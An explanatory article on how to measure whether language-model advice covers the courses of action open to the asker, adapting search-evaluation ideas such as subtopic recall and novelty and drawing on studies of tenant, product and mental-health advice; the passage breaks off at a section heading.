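# Measuring option coverage in open-ended language model advice

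## What it means for advice to cover the options

Option coverage is the extent to which advice presents the courses of action open to the person who asked for it. It matters for language models because people now ask them for help with decisions, and someone who asks what to do cannot easily tell what the answer left out. Researchers have measured a related property in search since 2003, scoring lists of results by how many sides of a request they cover.

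Someone might ask a chatbot, "My former landlord is keeping my deposit. What can I do?" There are at least six reasonable options, and the best one varies from person to person.

| Option | Share of askers it suits best |
|---|---|
| (a) Send the landlord a written demand | 0.35 |
| (b) Use mediation or a dispute scheme | 0.20 |
| (c) Go to small claims court | 0.20 |
| (d) Ask a tenants' union or legal aid for help | 0.15 |
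| (e) Complain to the housing authority | 0.05 |
| (f) Drop the matter | 0.05 |

Answer A has three passages, on the written demand, small claims court and mediation, in that order. Answer B has six, on (a), (a), (c), (a), (d) and (e), so three of them cover the written demand. Answer C lists twenty one-line suggestions: all six options, and fourteen that do not suit the request, such as withholding rent from a landlord the sender no longer pays. The shares and answers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple when a formula needs an example.

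Each answer would fail some senders. Answer A omits the tenants' union, which could help a sender who cannot face the landlord alone. Answer B omits mediation, which could help if the landlord would settle in front of a mediator. Answer C includes everything on the list, but the sender has to pick six sound suggestions out of twenty without knowing which they are. Neither A nor B mentions the option of letting the matter go, which may be sensible if the deposit was small and the landlord has moved abroad.

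Real messages of this kind are common. JUSTICE, a legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, surveyed 3,287 people across the UK. According to JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026), 1,428 of them had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those, about one in six, had used an AI chatbot to discuss it. One participant had written: "My landlord is claiming for all of my deposit […] What do i do?" According to JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs*, direct questions about rights and options were the most widespread use in the chats that people shared. The researchers left the quality of the replies to later work. Only 6% of the chatbot users relied on the chatbot alone, so the others may still hear from a friend or an advice line about an option missing from its answer.

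People seem to act on the advice language models give them. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who discussed a personal matter with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes, 75% reported following its advice.

Relationship advice offers an example of models leaving out options. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) compares four models' replies to 11,565 posts from online advice forums with the highest-scoring human reply to each post. The models used the vocabulary of warning signs about as often as the humans did, but when the humans told someone to leave a partner, the models tended not to. In one case, the top reply advised leaving, while the model suggested an open conversation about the partner's behaviour. The four models, which include GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite,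 are well behind today's best, and the highest-scoring reply is not necessarily the right advice. But even if leaving was not the right choice in that case, it was an option, and the model's reply did not mention it.

### What counts as an option

An *option* is a distinct course of action open to the person asking, including doing nothing. The *option space* is the set of all options relevant to the request, whether or not anyone has written them down. To score an answer, evaluators need a written list of options, called a *reference list*. In the example, this is the six rows of the table. A reference list only approximates the option space. The tenant could also offer to split the disputed sum, for instance, which isn't in the table. *Coverage* is how much of the option space an answer presents. Since nobody has a complete list of the option space, evaluators measure coverage against the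 reference list instead.

The gap between the list and the space of options affects how a score can be interpreted. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, compared models' product recommendations with the products that people had named in online replies to the same requests. If the replies name a Toyota Sienna and the model picks a Honda Odyssey, the pick counts as a mismatch, though the Odyssey may suit the buyer just as well. Across seven models and three kinds of product, the model's pick was among the products in the replies only 14.7% to 27.4% of the time. Bad advice could produce figures like these, but so could a community's preference for familiar brands or an incomplete list, and Hallak and colleagues say that the scores alone are not enough to distinguish these causes.

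Options also differ from facts, viewpoints and reasons. A rough test for an option is whether the sender could go and do it. "The law sets a deadline for returning deposits" is a fact, "landlords treat deposits as extra income" is a viewpoint, and "the court fee may use up whatever the tenant recovers" is a reason against option (c). A long answer about tenancy law might get every fact right and give both the landlord's side and the tenant's, but still offer the tenant only one option.

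This matters when borrowing methods from search evaluation, because most of the earlier work counts information. *Evaluating Generative Ad Hoc Information Retrieval* (Gienapp, Scells and colleagues, 2023) describes how search evaluation might extend to generated answers, and divides coverage into broad coverage (diverse information) and deep coverage (detailed information). Option coverage is a kind of breadth. If the second passage on the written demand in Answer B contains a draft of the letter, the draft helps the tenant but does not add an option. That passage is still *redundancy* as defined here, the repetition of an option that the answer has already presented.

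It is harder to decide where one option ends and the next begins. A demand letter from the tenant and the same letter from a solicitor might count as one option or two. Search researchers faced the same problem from the start. In *Beyond Independent Relevance*, Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty (2003) conceded that how finely to divide a topic into parts, and how to judge whether a document covers a part, are "inevitably vague and subjective".

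### How search evaluation came to measure coverage

The classical rule for ordering search results is the probability ranking principle, which ranks documents by how likely they are to be relevant to the person searching. To evaluate search engines, researchers build a test collection with a fixed set of documents and requests. They run several systems on the requests and pool the results. Human assessors then record a *relevance judgment* for each document in the pool, in the simplest case a yes or a no. Researchers can score any later system that searches the same documents by looking up these judgments, without anyone reading more documents.

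*Search Result Diversification* (Santos, Macdonald and Ounis, 2015) sets out two assumptions under which the probability ranking principle gives the best possible list. The system has to know each document's probability of relevance with certainty, and that probability must not depend on the other documents in the list. Ambiguous requests undermine the first assumption, and redundant results undermine the second.

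The problem with judging each document independently is clearest with copies. A second copy of a relevant page counts as exactly as relevant as the first, so a list made up of copies of one good page gets full marks. *Novelty and Diversity in Information Retrieval Evaluation* (Clarke, Kolla and colleagues, 2008) cites an earlier finding that more than 17% of the documents in GOV2, a large test collection of US government web pages, essentially duplicate other documents in it. Clarke and colleagues thought that deleting the duplicates would only hide the fault in the measure.

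Zhai and colleagues had already replaced the single yes or no with a list. They used data from TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference, a long-running series of shared search experiments. One TREC request asked for the applications of robotics in the world today. Assessors read the pooled documents, built up a list of 35 applications, including spot-welding and inventory control, and recorded which documents mentioned which. Each application is a *subtopic*, one of the distinct parts of a request that the results should cover. The 20 requests in the data had between 7 and 56 subtopics each. Under this scheme, a document's value depends on the other documents in the results, since a second article on spot-welding adds nothing. For the deposit request, the subtopics are options instead of applications, and the results are made up of *passages* instead of documents. A passage is a stretch of an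 answer that counts as one item.

Clarke and colleagues then distinguished two demands that are easy to confuse. *Novelty* is the need to avoid redundancy, and *diversity* is the need to resolve ambiguity.

Clarke and colleagues illustrate diversity with the web search "UPS". The person may want to track a parcel with United Parcel Service, buy an uninterruptible power supply or find the home page of the University of Puget Sound. In the results they reproduced from a commercial search engine in late 2007, a page on power supplies came third, between two pages about the parcel company, and the university came fifth. This order makes sense if parcel customers are the largest group of searchers but most of them find their page in the first two results. People who read further are then more likely to want a power supply.

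Novelty matters even when a request has only one meaning. For the query "Norwegian Cruise Lines", Clarke and colleagues took six questions about the company from a TREC test and recorded which ones each of ten newspaper articles answered. Two articles answered two questions each, and five answered one. Ranked by the number of questions answered, the only article that named the company's private island ties with the four others that answered one. If repeated answers don't count, it ranks third, because the top two articles already answer the questions that the other four do.

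The unit in this work is the *nugget*, usually a single piece of information that a document either contains or lacks. Clarke and colleagues extend the term to any yes-or-no property of a document. "Proposes mediation" is then a nugget too, so formulas for nuggets can be applied to options. Other papers use the terms aspects or intents, often for much the same thing. However, one person may want several subtopics, whereas *intents* are the needs of different people who send the same query. Someone who searches for "UPS" to track a parcel doesn't want a page on power supplies. The options for the deposit have features of both. They resemble subtopics because a tenant can use several in turn, such as sending a letter first and going to court if it fails. But the shares in the table treat them as intents, because they record which option suits which sender best.

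The measures in the search literature build on these ideas. Subtopic recall is the share of the listed subtopics that the results cover. Alpha-nDCG gives less credit when a subtopic is repeated or appears late, and intent-aware metrics weight each need by how many people have it.

### Where advice differs from a list of results

The most visible difference is that the person gets one text instead of a list. A list is already divided into items, and its reader decides which to open and when to stop looking. Someone has to divide a generated answer into items before any of the formulas apply. Gienapp and colleagues argue that, because reading the answer takes little effort, most people stop when they have what they need or have given up on it. They propose a model in which people read from the top, pay less attention as they go and stop once satisfied. They found no dedicated study of how people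 read generated answers, so they extrapolated from studies of how people read ordinary documents, and they leave open how steeply the credit for later statements should fall. Clarke and colleagues allow that repetition in a result list can help by making the reader more confident that something is true. That defence is weaker for Answer B, because the same model wrote all three passages on the written demand.

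Generated advice does not come from a fixed collection. A search engine ranks a finite set of existing documents, whereas Gienapp and colleagues describe a language model as ranking the infinite set of all possible texts. Evaluators therefore cannot score answers by looking up existing judgments, which is what saves so much work with test collections. Zhai and colleagues could assume that any document without a judgment covered no subtopic, an assumption they called strong but hoped would do for comparing systems. Under that assumption, nearly every generated answer would score zero, because answers may be new every time and so have no judgments.

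A collection also limits how well any system can do. No article in the cruise example explained why Grand Cayman had turned away one of the company's ships, so every ordering of those articles would do equally well on that question. A language model isn't limited to a collection, so it can always name another course of action, including one that does not fit the request or does not exist. A search engine may return a useless page, but only one that already exists. Scoring advice therefore requires measuring *validity* as well as coverage. Validity is the share of the options named in an answer that are sound for the request. The example includes Answer C for this reason.

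Advice goes to one person, and the model knows only some of that person's circumstances. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) counts a conversation as personal guidance when people ask what they specifically should do, and leaves out requests for general information. In work on search, Santos and colleagues call a query underspecified when its meaning is clear but the aspect that interests the user is not. For example, "james bond" might be about the books or the films. The person who typed it knows which they meant and will recognise the right result, but the tenant may not know that a signed inventory would decide the case, and cannot recognise an option that never appears. The shares in the table don't settle what this tenant should do either, because for one sender in twenty the best course is the complaint to the housing authority.

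When a situation is ambiguous, models often give advice as if they knew which reading was correct. *What Did They Mean?* (2026) tested GPT, Gemini and Claude models on ambiguous social situations, such as a friend who has not repaid a debt and may have forgotten or may be avoiding the subject. In 63 of 72 responses, the model recommended an action that presupposed one reading, though many of these responses first expressed uncertainty. The sample is small, and some of the advice may have been sound on either reading. For example, Gemini proposed a gentle conversation about the money, which seems reasonable whether the friend is forgetful or evasive. Guessing the facts early can reduce coverage because the model may leave out every option that only makes sense if the guess is wrong.

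Finally, advice ought to recommend as well as list. A search engine can return varied results and leave the choice to the reader, who knows what the search was for, but someone who asks "What can I do?" usually wants help choosing too. For Hallak and colleagues, good product advice is a recommendation that meets the buyer's firm requirements, rests on accurate facts and balances the buyer's preferences in a defensible way. Their example is a parent who needs a car with six seats for at most $20,000. They treat naming candidates, discarding unsuitable ones and picking one as separate steps, and they find that a model that names a product as a candidate does not necessarily choose it. Coverage measures the first step. An answer that tells the tenant to send a letter with a deadline, explains why, and mentions the court in case the landlord ignores it would score lower on coverage than one that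 describes all six options evenly, but it may be better advice.

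## Building the list of options an answer should cover

Coverage is the share of options on the reference list that an answer names, so the people who write the list influence every score. In the deposit example, Answer A names three of the six options and scores 3/6, or 0.50. If the list had omitted dropping the matter, the same answer would score 3/5, or 0.60. Evaluators who took that shorter list as complete would also count Answer C's "let it go" as another unsuitable suggestion, lowering its validity from 6/20 to 5/20.

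Lists in search evaluation vary a lot in length. *CoverageBench* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) adapted seven existing collections to measure how much of the relevant information a set of search results covers. The average request has 6.1 items in one collection, where the items are related questions from a conversation, and 29.7 in another, where they come from attributes of the documents, such as the part of the world an article is about. A score of 0.5 therefore means about three items in the first collection and fifteen in the second.

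### Where the entries come from

**Pooled search results.** TREC's assessors took their list of robotics applications from documents, so every entry has some evidence behind it. Zhai and colleagues report that the collection was 210,158 *Financial Times* articles published between 1991 and 1994. An application could therefore get onto the list only if the newspaper had covered it in those years and a participating system had found the article. A list of options built from web pages about deposits would similarly favour going to court over giving up, because solicitors have a reason to publish pages about court and hardly anyone has a reason to publish one about giving up.

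Query logs start from what people want instead of what someone has published. In *Inferring Query Intent from Reformulations and Clicks*, Radlinski, Szummer and Craswell (2010) collected the queries people typed within ten minutes of an original query, kept those that tended to lead to clicks on the same pages, and grouped them into intents. For the query "physical therapists", the editors of a TREC collection had guessed that people wanted to know about training, licensing and skills. The second most popular group in the logs was about salaries, which the editors hadn't mentioned. For "juvenile delinquency", people seemed more interested in causes and prevention than in punishment, which was on the editors' list. The developers of TREC's 2009 diversity task used this method to get a first indication of what people wanted.

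Even with logs of many millions of queries, seven of the 50 TREC queries had no usable follow-up queries. Requests for advice would probably lack them more often, since they can be a paragraph long and may never recur in the same words. Logs also contain only what people thought to type. Pothirattanachaikul, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Mining Alternative Actions from Community Q&A Corpus*, give the example of someone who searches for "sleeping pills" and doesn't know that a cup of hot milk or a stroll before bed might help. That person's later searches may well be about pills too. Pothirattanachaikul and colleagues instead looked for alternatives on a community question-and-answer site, where other people can suggest things the asker hadn't considered.

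**Experts.** A housing lawyer can list remedies that few tenants have heard of, but may not think to list dropping the dispute, because people who do that rarely see a lawyer. Instructions to the experts can correct for this, and the expert lists in an audit of mental health advice, described in the next section, include entries for "no treatment".

Experts also disagree about what belongs on a list. The pyramid method, which comes from research on automatic summaries, handles this disagreement by weighting items. Several assessors identify the items a good summary should contain. According to Samuel and colleagues, each item's weight is the number of assessors who identified it. If five housing advisers wrote lists, an option that all five named would count five times as much as an option that only one named. These weights measure how well known an option is among advisers, but a remedy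 that only one of them knows could still be the best one for the sender.

**Surveys of people.** Tenants who have lost a deposit can report what they tried, including steps an expert might think too simple to list, such as asking the next tenant whether the supposed damage exists. But they can't report options they never heard of, and those who got their money back may be more likely to reply. Some viewpoint benchmarks, such as OvertonBench with its opinion groups and PluralEval with its crowd claims, also draw on the public (see subtopic recall).

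**Pooled model answers.** Evaluators could also ask a dozen models the same question and merge the options in their answers. The closest precedent in search evaluation is NTCIR, a series of shared experiments based in Japan. Samuel and colleagues describe how participating systems generated subtopics for an ambiguous query, and assessors then grouped these into intents and voted on how likely each intent was. NTCIR's list could grow with the submissions, unlike the subtopics in TREC's web track, which were fixed in advance.

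Pooling takes little work, and it works for requests that nobody has made before. But an option missing from every model's answer is also missing from the list, so no model loses marks for leaving it out. Suppose none of the models in *Recognition Without Authorization* mentioned leaving a partner in reply to a post where the human adviser recommended it. A list pooled from their answers would make those answers look complete. Models in the pool also have an advantage over models outside it, because their own unusual suggestions are on the list.

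### Product recommendations from Reddit and Stack Exchange

Forum replies seem useful as a reference list because several people have already answered the same request. Hallak and colleagues used them to study product advice, and their results help show what such a list can and cannot support.

Hallak and colleagues collected requests from Reddit, a discussion site, and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The Reddit requests dated from early 2019 and covered cars (800), laptops (800) and headphones (226). The 3,711 Stack Exchange requests were about software and hardware. The lists of options were based on few replies. A typical car request had five top-level replies, a typical headphone request three, and a typical Stack Exchange request one. On Reddit, the references were product names extracted from the top-level comments. Hallak and colleagues warn that these can include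 products that someone named only for comparison or to criticise.

To test whether a model would list the community's products, they gave requests to Llama-70B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. They asked it for three lists of 20 plausible products, merged the lists, and then had it choose one product from the merged list three times.

| Product | Requests | Product from the replies in first 10 | Product from the replies in first 40 | Chosen when available |
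|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptops | 176 | 85.8% | 95.5% | 47.0% |
| Cars | 171 | 59.6% | 76.6% | 26.5% |
| Headphones | 49 | 49.0% | 57.1% | 39.3% |

The middle columns use a looser measure than coverage as defined here, because a single match is enough. If the replies name five laptops and the model's 40 candidates include one of them, the request counts as a success, though the model has covered only a fifth of the list.

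When a product is missing from the candidates, the model may still contain information about it. In a separate test on cars, Hallak and colleagues measured the probability Llama-70B assigned to each product name with and without the request. The request raised the probability for 28 of 69 products that the model had left out of its list.

Models named products from the replies far more often than they chose them. Llama-70B had such a product among its candidates for 77% of car requests but chose one for only about one in five. When the newer GPT-5.4 had a product from the replies among its candidates, it chose one 30.9% of the time for cars and 24.0% for headphones. A model that lists 40 cars, including the community's favourite, gets full coverage credit for naming the favourite even if it recommends another car.

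In another experiment, Hallak and colleagues gave four models a list of five products, one from the replies to a request and four popular ones that the replies didn't mention. When the models could see the request, they picked the product from the replies 46.0% to 62.5% of the time for Reddit requests and 91.3% to 96.7% of the time for Stack Exchange requests. This gap may not mean that models understand software buyers better than car buyers, because the way the researchers built the list made the right answer guessable. The product from the replies was often the least popular of the five, and always picking the least popular product, without reading the request, did better than every model on every kind of product.

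Six models each recommended a car three times for each of 150 requests. Whenever the recommendation differed from a car that the researchers had taken from the community's replies, the same model compared the two cars twice, once in each order, without being told where either came from. It chose the community's car both times in only 1.9% to 6.5% of these cases, depending on the model. For laptops, the figures were 11.0% for GPT-5.4 and 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8.

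The experiment can't settle whether the models are right and the community wrong, mainly because each model was judging its own recommendation. If a model picks a car because it overrates the brand or has the running costs wrong, it may well make the same mistake in the comparison. The names from the replies were also often less specific than the models' picks, which may have made them harder to defend. The lowest figure, 1.9%, is for Llama-8B, which in about a quarter of its trials chose whichever car came first, even when the order was swapped. No people judged independently which car suited the buyer.

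Checking the cars against the buyer's requirements would be better evidence but is hard to do at scale. Hallak and colleagues tried it with 3,129 answers to requests that specified a drivetrain or transmission. They confirmed that 356 recommendations met the requirement and 34 did not. The other 2,739 were in neither group, often because the answer didn't identify the exact version of the car or the records didn't cover it.

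For option coverage, this suggests using replies to find candidate options and having someone else decide which are sound. A reply is fair evidence that an option exists but much weaker evidence that it is good.

### How finely to divide the options

After collecting candidate options, whoever compiles the list has to decide which of them are the same. *Metrics for Assessing Sets of Subtopics*, by Radlinski, Szummer and Craswell, proposes four measurable properties of the mapping from a query to its intents, with the aim of making the choice of intents for test collections more principled. For options, much of the difficulty is deciding how finely to divide them.

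In the deposit example, a tenant could go to small claims court by filing alone, paying a solicitor to file, or filing jointly with former flatmates. The list has six rows if court takes up one row, and eight if each route gets its own. Suppose one answer describes only the three routes through court, while another proposes a written demand and mediation.

| Reference list | Three routes through court | Demand and mediation |
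|---|---|---|
| Six rows | 1/6 = 0.17 | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Eight rows | 3/8 = 0.38 | 2/8 = 0.25 |

Splitting an option can change which answer ranks higher, even though neither answer has changed. A workable rule is to split an option when the person asking could reasonably accept one part and reject the other. Filing a claim alone costs little but takes some confidence, while a solicitor might cost more than the deposit, so these probably deserve separate rows. Sending the demand by email or by post can probably share one row. The author should settle on a rule before seeing any answers, because it would otherwise be easy to split the options that a favoured model tends to name.

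Another solution is to keep both levels in a *hierarchy*. For example, TREC's list for the query "defender" has one entry for the home page of the anti-spyware program Windows Defender and another for reports about the program. A hierarchy puts both entries under one parent. The evaluator can then score the answer at each level and average the results.

For the deposit, the upper level could have four entries: write to the landlord, get outside help, go to court and drop the matter. Outside help would cover mediation, the tenants' union and the housing authority. The lower level would have the eight rows. The answer about court covers 1/4 of the upper level and 3/8 of the lower, which averages to 0.31. The answer with the demand and mediation covers 2/4 and 2/8, which averages to 0.38. This ranking seems right, since the second answer offers two different courses of action. But it depends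 on how the levels are weighted, because the second answer scores higher only if the upper level carries more than a third of the weight.

### What missing options do to a comparison

An incomplete list would matter less if it changed every system's score by the same amount. Song, Qi and colleagues (2010), in *Constructing a Test Collection with Multi-Intent Queries*, tested whether it does. They chose 50 ambiguous search queries and took an initial list of meanings for each from Wikipedia. Seven assessors then read about 248 documents per query and added any new meanings they found.

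The average list grew from 5.8 meanings to 15.8. For the query "TREC", the list grew from four to 24. One of the additions, the Tennessee Real Estate Commission, attracted far more clicks than the Text Retrieval Conference, which was on the original list. But some of the growth came from dividing meanings more finely. The 24 meanings include "trec horse rider", "BHS TREC sport" and "TREC-UK sport of TREC", which all seem to refer to the same equestrian sport.

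The assessors read results for the original query and for more specific queries based on each meaning in the initial list. They would have missed about a third of the meanings if they had read only the results for the original query. The equivalent for advice would be to ask models and experts what the tenant should do, and also to ask them about mediation or legal aid specifically.

Song and colleagues then made 100 artificial sets of search results by shuffling the results of two real search engines. They ranked the sets using the short lists and again using the long ones, with a score that averages over the meanings of each query. They compared the rankings using *Kendall's tau*, which is 1 for identical rankings, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. When every meaning counted equally, tau was only 0.179, so the two rankings put a pair of sets in the same order about 59%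 of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When they weighted the meanings by clicks, tau was 0.425, or about 71% agreement. The weights probably help because many of the added meanings are rare and therefore get little weight.

These figures may exaggerate the problem. Random shuffles of the same results are likely to be close in quality, so a small change can alter their ranking. Real systems might differ enough to keep the same ranking, and Song and colleagues wanted to repeat the test with them.

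Their comparison of two engines on the query "TREC" shows how the choice of list and weights can change the engines' relative scores. Both engines returned the Texas Real Estate Commission first and the Text Retrieval Conference third. One also returned the Toronto Renewable Energy Co-operative, which wasn't on the short list, so the engines tied when scored with that list. With the long list and equal weights, the engine that found the co-operative scored about seven times as high as the other (0.0121 against 0.0017). This was partly because only one page in the pool was about the co-operative, so finding it earned a lot of credit. With click weights, the engines scored almost the same, at 0.0231 and 0.0229.

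The same can happen with advice. If one answer tells the tenant to offer to split the disputed sum and an otherwise identical answer does not, both get the same score on the six-row list.

### Estimating how many options are missing

With two separate lists, we can roughly estimate how many options are missing from both. The method is *capture-recapture*, which ecologists use to count animals. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they make a second catch and check what share of it is marked.

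Suppose experts list 12 options for a request, a community lists 10, and six options are on both lists. Together they have named 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 options. The community found six of the experts' 12, which is half. If it also found half of all the options that exist, then its 10 options are half of the total, and about 20 exist. In general:

estimated total = (options on first list × options on second list) ÷ options on both

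Here that is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20, so about four options are missing from the combined list.

When a list has 16 of the 20 sound options, an answer that covers 12 of those 16 scores 0.75. Its true coverage is between 12/20 (0.60), if it names none of the four missing options, and 16/20 (0.80), if it names all four. The score is exactly right if the answer names three of the four, but that seems optimistic, since options that neither the experts nor the community thought of are probably hard for a model to think of too. Evaluators can narrow the range by reading the answer for sound options that aren't on the list. If they find one, the estimate becomes 13/20, or 0.65.

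This estimate depends on the two lists being *independent*, meaning that an option the experts named is no more likely to appear on the community's list than one they left out. In practice, both groups tend to name the obvious options, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

For example, suppose 24 options actually exist, eight obvious and 16 obscure. The experts name six obvious options and six obscure ones, and the community names six obvious and four obscure. If the lists are independent within each group, the expected overlap is 6 × 6 ÷ 8 = 4.5 obvious options and 6 × 4 ÷ 16 = 1.5 obscure ones, for a total of six. These counts are the same as before, so the estimate is still 20, but the combined list is missing eight options instead of four. The answer's true coverage could be anywhere from 12/24 to 20/24, or 0.50 to 0.83.

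The problem is worse when one source draws on the other, or when both draw on the same material. Forum members may repeat what they read on an advice charity's website, and two language models may share much of their training text. If one model lists 12 options, another lists 10 and they share nine, the estimated total is 13.3. Together they have listed 13, so the combined list looks almost complete, but the overlap may only reflect the models' similarity. The overlap also can't reveal an option that neither source would ever mention, such as letting the landlord keep the money.

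Sources with different specialities cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If the experts name mostly legal remedies and the community names mostly practical ones, few options will be on both lists. With an overlap of four instead of six, the estimate rises to 30. Unsound entries also raise the estimate. If two of the community's 10 options turn out to be useless, and the experts named neither, removing them lowers the estimate from 20 to 12 × 8 ÷ 6 = 16.

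With lists this short, the estimate also depends heavily on individual decisions about what counts as the same option. The experts might write "send a letter before action", a formal warning of a court claim, where the community writes "tell him you'll sue". If evaluators count these as two options instead of one, the overlap drops from six to five and the estimate rises from 20 to 24. If they keep that match and find one more, the overlap rises to seven and the estimate falls to about 17.

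## Finding the options in an answer and matching them to the list

Evaluators make the same kind of decision whenever they score an answer. The reference list has one row per option, and they have to turn the answer's prose into a yes or a no for each row. Suppose a chatbot tells the tenant: "Write to your landlord and give him 14 days to pay. If he ignores you, you can use the small claims court without a lawyer. A firm letter that mentions court often works. I wouldn't bother with the housing authority, because it can't order a refund."

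| Words in the reply | Stance | Row on the list |
|---|---|---|
| "Write to your landlord" | Recommended | (a) Written demand |
| "the small claims court" | Recommended if the letter fails | (c) Small claims court |
| "A firm letter" | Recommended | (a) again |
| "the housing authority" | Advised against | (e) Housing authority |

To fill in this table, the evaluator extracts the options the reply names, records its *stance* towards each, merges the two letters into one option, and matches the results to the list. The evaluator must also decide how much a reply has to say about an option for it to count, since this reply has only one sentence about the court.

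The reply scores 3/6 if every named option counts and 2/6 if discouraged ones do not. A tenant who reads it learns that the housing authority exists, but may reject a sound option because the reply gives a bad reason against it. Recording the reply's stance on each option lets evaluators report both scores.

### An audit of mental health advice

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) carried out most of these steps on a large scale. They wrote 19 short case descriptions, or vignettes, of which 17 described conditions such as obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and two were controls that probably called for no treatment. Each vignette had three versions: a clinician's notes about a patient, a caregiver's account of a relative, and a patient's own message with typing errors. Each version ended with one of five questions. One was open ("What would you recommend for me?"),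 and the others asked about medication, therapy, procedures or apps. The researchers sent all 285 combinations to each of 41 models three times, which produced 35,055 answers.

Flathers and colleagues listed 139 medications, 69 psychotherapies, 34 procedures and 101 digital tools. They drew on their own knowledge and on reference works such as the drug database DrugBank, had AI agents search for gaps, and then had specialists review each list. They also asked 29 of the models to rate every option for each case from −3 to +3, and they included discredited practices such as lobotomy to have something at the bottom of the scale. A good answer shouldn't cover lobotomy, so these aren't reference lists in the sense used here. Flathers and colleagues chose not to define right answers, because experts disagree about many of the treatments. They report how often models named each option, not what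 share of the sound options an answer covered.

They compared four language models as judges for extracting the options and chose GPT-5.6 Luna. It copied out each treatment or resource and labelled it as recommended, neutral, advised against or mixed. "Mixed" meant the answer recommended one use and discouraged another. A treatment to try if the first one fails counted as recommended. General words like "therapy" did not count as options.

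Eight members of the team then checked the judge's work, with two people labelling each answer. They used 100 answers to improve the instructions and kept 200 for the final test. The table gives the results of that test as *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for agreement no better than chance.

| Decision | Between two people | Between judge and people |
|---|---|---|
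| Advised against or not | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Which of the four stances | 0.61 | 0.67 |

The judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. In the first round, people had disagreed mostly about whether an answer recommended a treatment or only mentioned it. The main analysis avoids this problem by counting neutral and mixed mentions as recommendations, on the grounds that naming a treatment to someone who asked for suggestions works much like recommending it.

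When both people gave an item the same label, the judge agreed with them on 97.1% of recommended items and 86.3% of those advised against. It agreed on 75.0% of neutral items and 76.5% of mixed ones, but the comparison included only 28 neutral and 17 mixed items.

The test also suggests that the judge found 98% of the treatments and that 99% of what it extracted was genuine. Flathers and colleagues think these figures are probably too high, because confirming a highlighted treatment took two clicks, while reporting a missed one meant finding it and copying it out.

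Their instructions would need changes to work for the deposit. They define an intervention as something a person could seek, obtain or be referred to, which leaves out advice like "give it a few weeks". A judge with those instructions would probably never extract option (f), which is to drop the matter. Evaluators need to tell the judge that doing nothing counts as an option.

### What the dictionary left unmatched

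The judge extracted 494,328 mentions, about 14 per answer. A dictionary of generic names, brand names, aliases and abbreviations then matched only 40.2% of them to the lists.

Many of the other 59.8% of mentions, such as support organisations, laboratory tests and recreational drugs, had no entry to match, so they weren't failures of the dictionary. Others were brand names missing from the dictionary. An answer loses credit for an option it named if the dictionary lacks the brand name, but no answer can get credit for an option missing from the list. Evaluators can tell these two problems apart by reading a sample of the unmatched mentions. Flathers and colleagues plan to add new treatments they find this way to the next version of the lists.

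Many of the unmatched mentions were classes of drug instead of particular drugs. An answer that recommends "an antidepressant" gives the patient some information but doesn't name a particular drug, such as sertraline. Similarly, an answer about the deposit might suggest "some outside help" without naming mediation. If the list has one level for general categories and another for specific options, an evaluator can credit that answer for outside help but not for mediation.

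### How the options varied with the asker

Models recommended some treatments to clinicians that they often left out of answers to patients. The clearest case is lisdexamfetamine, the only medication with US approval for binge-eating disorder. In response to open questions, models recommended it in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% to caregivers and 18% to patients. When the question was about medication, the figures were 91%, 83% and 79%. So the models usually connected the drug with the patient's description, but they seldom mentioned it unless the patient asked about medication.

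This gap may not be entirely due to who was asking, because the clinician's version named the diagnosis, while the patient's described eating out of control four or five nights a week. There may also be good reasons for caution, since the drug is a stimulant that can harm people with similar-looking conditions. But the models seem to have left it out even though they rated it suitable. Twenty of the rated models never recommended it to patients who asked the open question, yet gave it an average rating of +2.2 for those same patients.

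Similarly, for OCD, models recommended the antipsychotics aripiprazole and risperidone in 85% and 83% of answers to clinicians across the open and medication questions, but in only 13% to 19% of answers to patients and caregivers. Testing only with clinicians' notes would therefore greatly overstate how often models recommend these drugs to patients.

The wording of the question also affects which options models mention. For the vignette about ordinary stress, models recommended the meditation app Headspace in 84% of answers to the question about apps, but in 6.5% of answers to the open question. An evaluator who wants to know whether a tenant would hear about mediation should therefore ask "What can I do?" rather than "Should I try mediation?"

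### Dictionaries, judge models and embeddings

A dictionary takes little compute and gives the same result every time. It works well for drugs because they have names, which most courses of action lack. "Let it go", "write it off" and "put it down to experience" all mean dropping the matter, and no dictionary is likely to contain every such phrase. "Let it go" could also refer to a different option, such as not replying to a rude email.

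A judge model can use the surrounding sentence, but that doesn't make it better at every matching task. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) compares ways of checking whether items that models recommended exist in a catalogue. The judge's estimate of the overall rate was off by 0.075 in its worst catalogue, while the five alternatives were off by 0.282 to 0.526 in theirs. But on data from Yelp, a local business review site, a simple rule comparing the words in two names did slightly better than the judge.

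The judge's overall rate was also more accurate than its individual decisions. It made 8 false matches and missed 16 real ones, but these errors partly cancelled out, so the overall rate was off by only four percentage points. Similarly, a model's average coverage can be about right even when many of its answers have the wrong score.

The third method uses *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. An evaluator could count an option as covered if a passage's numbers are close enough to the option's. But the numbers for "take him to court" and "court isn't worth it" are probably close too, because both are about going to court. *Decompose, Estimate, Select* (Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel, 2026) describes a related problem in search, where a relevant document can look unlike the others and still add little new information.

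Embeddings are more useful for narrowing down the choices. For example, an evaluator with a list of 100 options could use them to find the five closest to a passage, then have a judge decide which of the five, if any, the passage proposes. But even the closest match can be poor. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) used embeddings to find the Reddit comment closest to each of several hundred opinions. People who checked 100 of these comments rated their relevance to the topic at 3.31 out of 5 on average, and at least one comment got a zero.

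### Paraphrases that look like new options

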